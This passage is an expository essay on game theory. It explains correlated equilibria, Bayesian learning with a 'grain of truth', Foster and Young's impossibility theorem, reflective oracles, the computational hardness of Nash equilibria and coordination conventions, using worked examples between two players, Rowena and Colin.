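Suppose a mediator randomly picks one of the three outcomes without a crash and privately tells each driver what to do. If Rowena hears "drive on", she knows that Colin has heard "swerve", so she gets 7 by obeying and only 6 by swerving. If she hears "swerve", Colin is equally likely to have heard either instruction. She then gets 4 on average by swerving and 3.5 by driving on, so she obeys again. The same is true for Colin.

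Colin swerves two thirds of the time. An observer who knows this but hears neither instruction has an average Brier score of 0.22 when predicting his choice. Rowena's average is 0.17, because she can sometimes infer his instruction from her own. Colin scores 0 because he knows what he will do.

Rowena also has to consider what she would have done if she had heard the other instruction, because Colin doesn't know which one she heard. Aumann says a player must begin by looking at the whole situation, including herself, as an outside observer would.

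His theorem, like his agreement theorem, assumes a common prior. Hédoin (2016) calls this assumption controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*.

### Learning from earlier rounds

Players who start with different expectations might still learn to predict one another by playing repeatedly. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found conditions under which they do. Each player starts with beliefs about what strategies the others might use over the whole series of rounds, revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best reply to them. If each player's beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, the players will almost certainly learn to predict one another. Game theorists call this condition on beliefs a "grain of truth".

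A small grain can be enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Rowena thinks there is a 99% chance that Colin is tossing a fair coin and a 1% chance that he is alternating between heads and tails, starting with heads. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation. After ten such rounds, she is 91% sure that he is alternating, and after twenty, 99.99% sure. If she had initially given alternation no chance, no evidence would have changed her mind.

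But Colin is also learning about Rowena. Once she starts matching his pattern, he will notice that he is losing and abandon it. His real strategy is to alternate until she catches on, and she gave that strategy no probability.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this problem is general. In games like this one, it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies that players with those beliefs would actually follow. Suppose Rowena and Colin each assume that the other is tossing a biased coin, and at first consider every bias equally likely. If Colin has shown seven heads and three tails, Rowena gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, in the next round, so her best reply is to play heads for certain. Colin reasons in the same way, so he will also play one side for certain. Both consider a wide range of biases and revise their beliefs correctly, but neither considers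 that the other might not be tossing a coin.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's argument leaves open whether a cleverer way of learning would succeed. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) shows that in some games no way of learning succeeds. It begins with a version of matching pennies in which the players win treats.

| | Colin plays heads | Colin plays tails |
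|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays heads | Colin buys Rowena an ice cream | Rowena buys Colin a coke |
| Rowena plays tails | Rowena buys Colin a bag of chips | Colin buys Rowena a milkshake |

They play once a day. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each treat. For now, we assume they care only about the current round.

Colin has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. If Rowena expects tails, she will play tails to get the milkshake. But if Colin is good at predicting her, he will foresee this and play heads, which makes her forecast wrong. If she foresees that, she will switch to heads, and he should then switch to tails.

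This feedback loop can end with both players forecasting well only if at least one of them is really mixing. A rational player mixes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same. To see how unlikely that is, suppose buying any treat costs Colin 1, chips are worth 1 to him and a coke is worth 2. If Rowena plays heads with probability p, the two sides are worth the same to him when

−p + (1 − p) = 2p − (1 − p)

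which gives p = 0.4. He therefore mixes only if he forecasts a probability of exactly 0.4. If a coke were worth 2.01 to him, the forecast would have to be about 0.3992 instead.

His forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and what he has seen. Each round has four possible outcomes, so after ten rounds there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible histories and at most that many possible forecasts. But his taste for coke could be any number in a continuous range, so the probability that it exactly fits one of these forecasts is zero. The same is true for Rowena, and after any number of rounds. Therefore, in every round, at least one of them is making a bad forecast.

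James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about the current round can't learn a mixed equilibrium. Foster and Young's main achievement was to extend it to players who care about the future. Such players have more time to detect patterns and more reason to experiment. Their theorem has the following conditions.

- The game starts as a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and at every Nash equilibrium both players give every act some probability.
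- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range. Each player sees only their own payoffs.
- The players are perfectly rational, value future rounds less than present ones, and learn only from what the other does.

If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs and with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

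The proof starts from the assumption that both players forecast well for many rounds in a row. Either can get a payoff close to zero by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs add up to nearly zero, so neither can expect to gain much. But if Rowena were nearly certain to play heads in some round, Colin would foresee it and make a substantial gain. Both must therefore randomize in every one of those rounds. So playing heads throughout those rounds and then following the best plan must be worth exactly as much to Rowena as doing the same with tails. With her other payoffs held fixed, this can be true for at most one value of her general gain from playing heads, and the probability of drawing that value is zero.

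### What the players can't predict

Foster and Young measure a forecast against the other player's strategy, not the coin that appears. Let p_t be the probability of heads that Rowena forecasts for round t, and q_t the probability with which Colin actually intends to play it. She learns to predict him if her average squared error over T rounds approaches zero as T grows:

Σ (p_t − q_t)² / T → 0

This allows her some bad forecasts, as long as they become rare enough. If Colin tosses a fair coin, a forecast of 1/2 is perfect by this measure, even though she guesses his coin correctly only half the time. If he has privately decided on heads, the same forecast has an error of 0.25. Players with well-founded beliefs could correctly forecast that half of all possible Colins will play heads and still be wrong about the one they face.

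The theorem also doesn't apply to an outside observer. Foster and Young mention a simple learning rule called fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will play each side as often as in the past. In ordinary matching pennies, the overall share of heads then approaches one half for both players, but the individual choices can still follow an obvious pattern. Suppose Rowena starts as if she had seen 1.5 heads and 2 tails from Colin, and he starts as if he had seen 2 heads and 1.5 tails from her. They then make the following choices.

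| Rounds | Rowena | Colin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | Tails | Rowena |
| 2–3 | Tails | Heads | Colin |
| 4–6 | Heads | Heads | Rowena |
| 7–10 | Heads | Tails | Colin |
| 11–15 | Tails | Tails | Rowena |
| 16–21 | Tails | Heads | Colin |

From round 2 to round 21, Colin is right 12 times out of 20 about which side Rowena is more likely to play. An observer who predicts that she will do the same as last time is right 18 times. An observer who also knows both players' starting beliefs and their learning rule can predict every coin. Colin could copy the first observer's method, but he would then win more often, and Rowena's runs would soon look different. The observer's forecasts stay accurate because neither player reacts to them.

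The theorem also requires private payoffs. When the prize is a dollar and both players value money in the same simple way, the game has one equilibrium. If both know this and play it, each can forecast the other's probabilities perfectly. In the treats game, neither player knows the other's payoffs, and neither can learn them precisely enough by watching the other's choices.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

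Nachbar's problem is partly one of computing power. If Rowena considers every strategy that a program could follow, no program can work out her best reply to all of them. Colin, if he considers the same strategies, therefore gives hers no probability. If both consider only strategies that can be computed within a time limit, their best replies will tend to take longer than that, and so fall outside the strategies they consider.

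Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) by giving every player access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program will output 1 greater than 0.5?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than the figure in the question and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

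The random answers prevent the contradiction that defeats a perfect forecaster in the halting problem. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer were always yes, the chance would be 0, and if it were always no, the chance would be 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. However, the oracle's answer then gives us no information about what the program will output on a particular run.

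With this device, a player can give some probability to every strategy that a program with access to the oracle could follow. The player's best reply is also such a strategy, so the other players can give it some probability too. Players of equal power can therefore all have a grain of truth about one another.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that Bayesian players of this kind approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in repeated games whose rules and payoffs they know. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The result extends to unknown games if the players use Thompson sampling. Each player then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to their credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true.

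This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their players don't know each other's payoffs, and each always chooses the better act, however small the difference. A player who uses Thompson sampling sometimes chooses a slightly worse act, and so can mix between acts without being exactly indifferent.

No program can work as a reflective oracle. The 2025 paper shows that its players' strategies are nevertheless "limit-computable", which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has. The halting problem is limit-computable. We can run a program, guess that it will run forever, and change the guess if it stops. We will change our guess at most once, but while the program is still running, we can't be sure the guess is final. Rowena has to show her penny at a definite time, so a guess that will eventually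 be right may be no use to her.

### Finding an equilibrium and choosing between several

An observer who expects players to reach an equilibrium still has to work out what it is. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. His proof used a fixed-point theorem, like the proof that a self-fulfilling forecast exists. It gave no fast way to find an equilibrium.

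Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that there may be no fast way to find an equilibrium. They related the problem to finding a dead end in a huge maze of one-way passages, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with a way out and no way in. If you keep walking, you will reach a dead end, because the maze is finite and you can never re-enter a room. But if the maze has 2^100 rooms, the walk could take longer than the age of the universe. They proved that any fast method for finding equilibria in three-player games, or even very close approximations to them, would also give a fast method for finding a dead end in every such maze. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. Nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists, but most experts doubt that there is one.

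This is a problem for the players as well as the observer. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. If some process quickly led players to an equilibrium in every game, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating that process. But the result concerns the hardest games. Two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, like matching pennies, are easy to solve even when they are large.

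Aumann notes that correlated equilibria are also easier to find, because simple inequalities define them. In chicken, let a be the probability that both drivers swerve, b that only Colin drives on, c that only Rowena drives on, and d that they crash. Both drivers will obey the mediator as long as b and c are each at least a/2 and at least 2d. Standard software can solve much longer lists of such inequalities.

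Even players who know every equilibrium may not know which one to expect. In a game called the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but can't contact each other. Rowena prefers the ballet and Colin the boxing. If they meet, the one who gets their first choice gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. If they miss each other, both get 0. Both going to the ballet is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the boxing. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than either would get by always giving way to the other.

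Rowena and Colin may know each other's utilities exactly, know that they are both rational and have unlimited computing power, and still not know where to go. Rowena should choose the ballet if she expects Colin to go there, but he should go there only if he expects her to choose it. Aumann thought that many people would find this reasoning circular, even in a game with only one equilibrium.

The couple could solve the problem by agreeing to go to the ballet when it rains and to the boxing when it doesn't. Each can then predict the other perfectly, and each gets 1.5 on average if it rains half the time. An observer who sees the rain but doesn't know about the agreement can't tell where they will go.

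A convention serves the same purpose for people who have never met. A visitor could know everything about cars and roads, and know that every driver wants to avoid a collision, and still be unable to work out which side of the road people drive on. The visitor could find out by watching one car go past.
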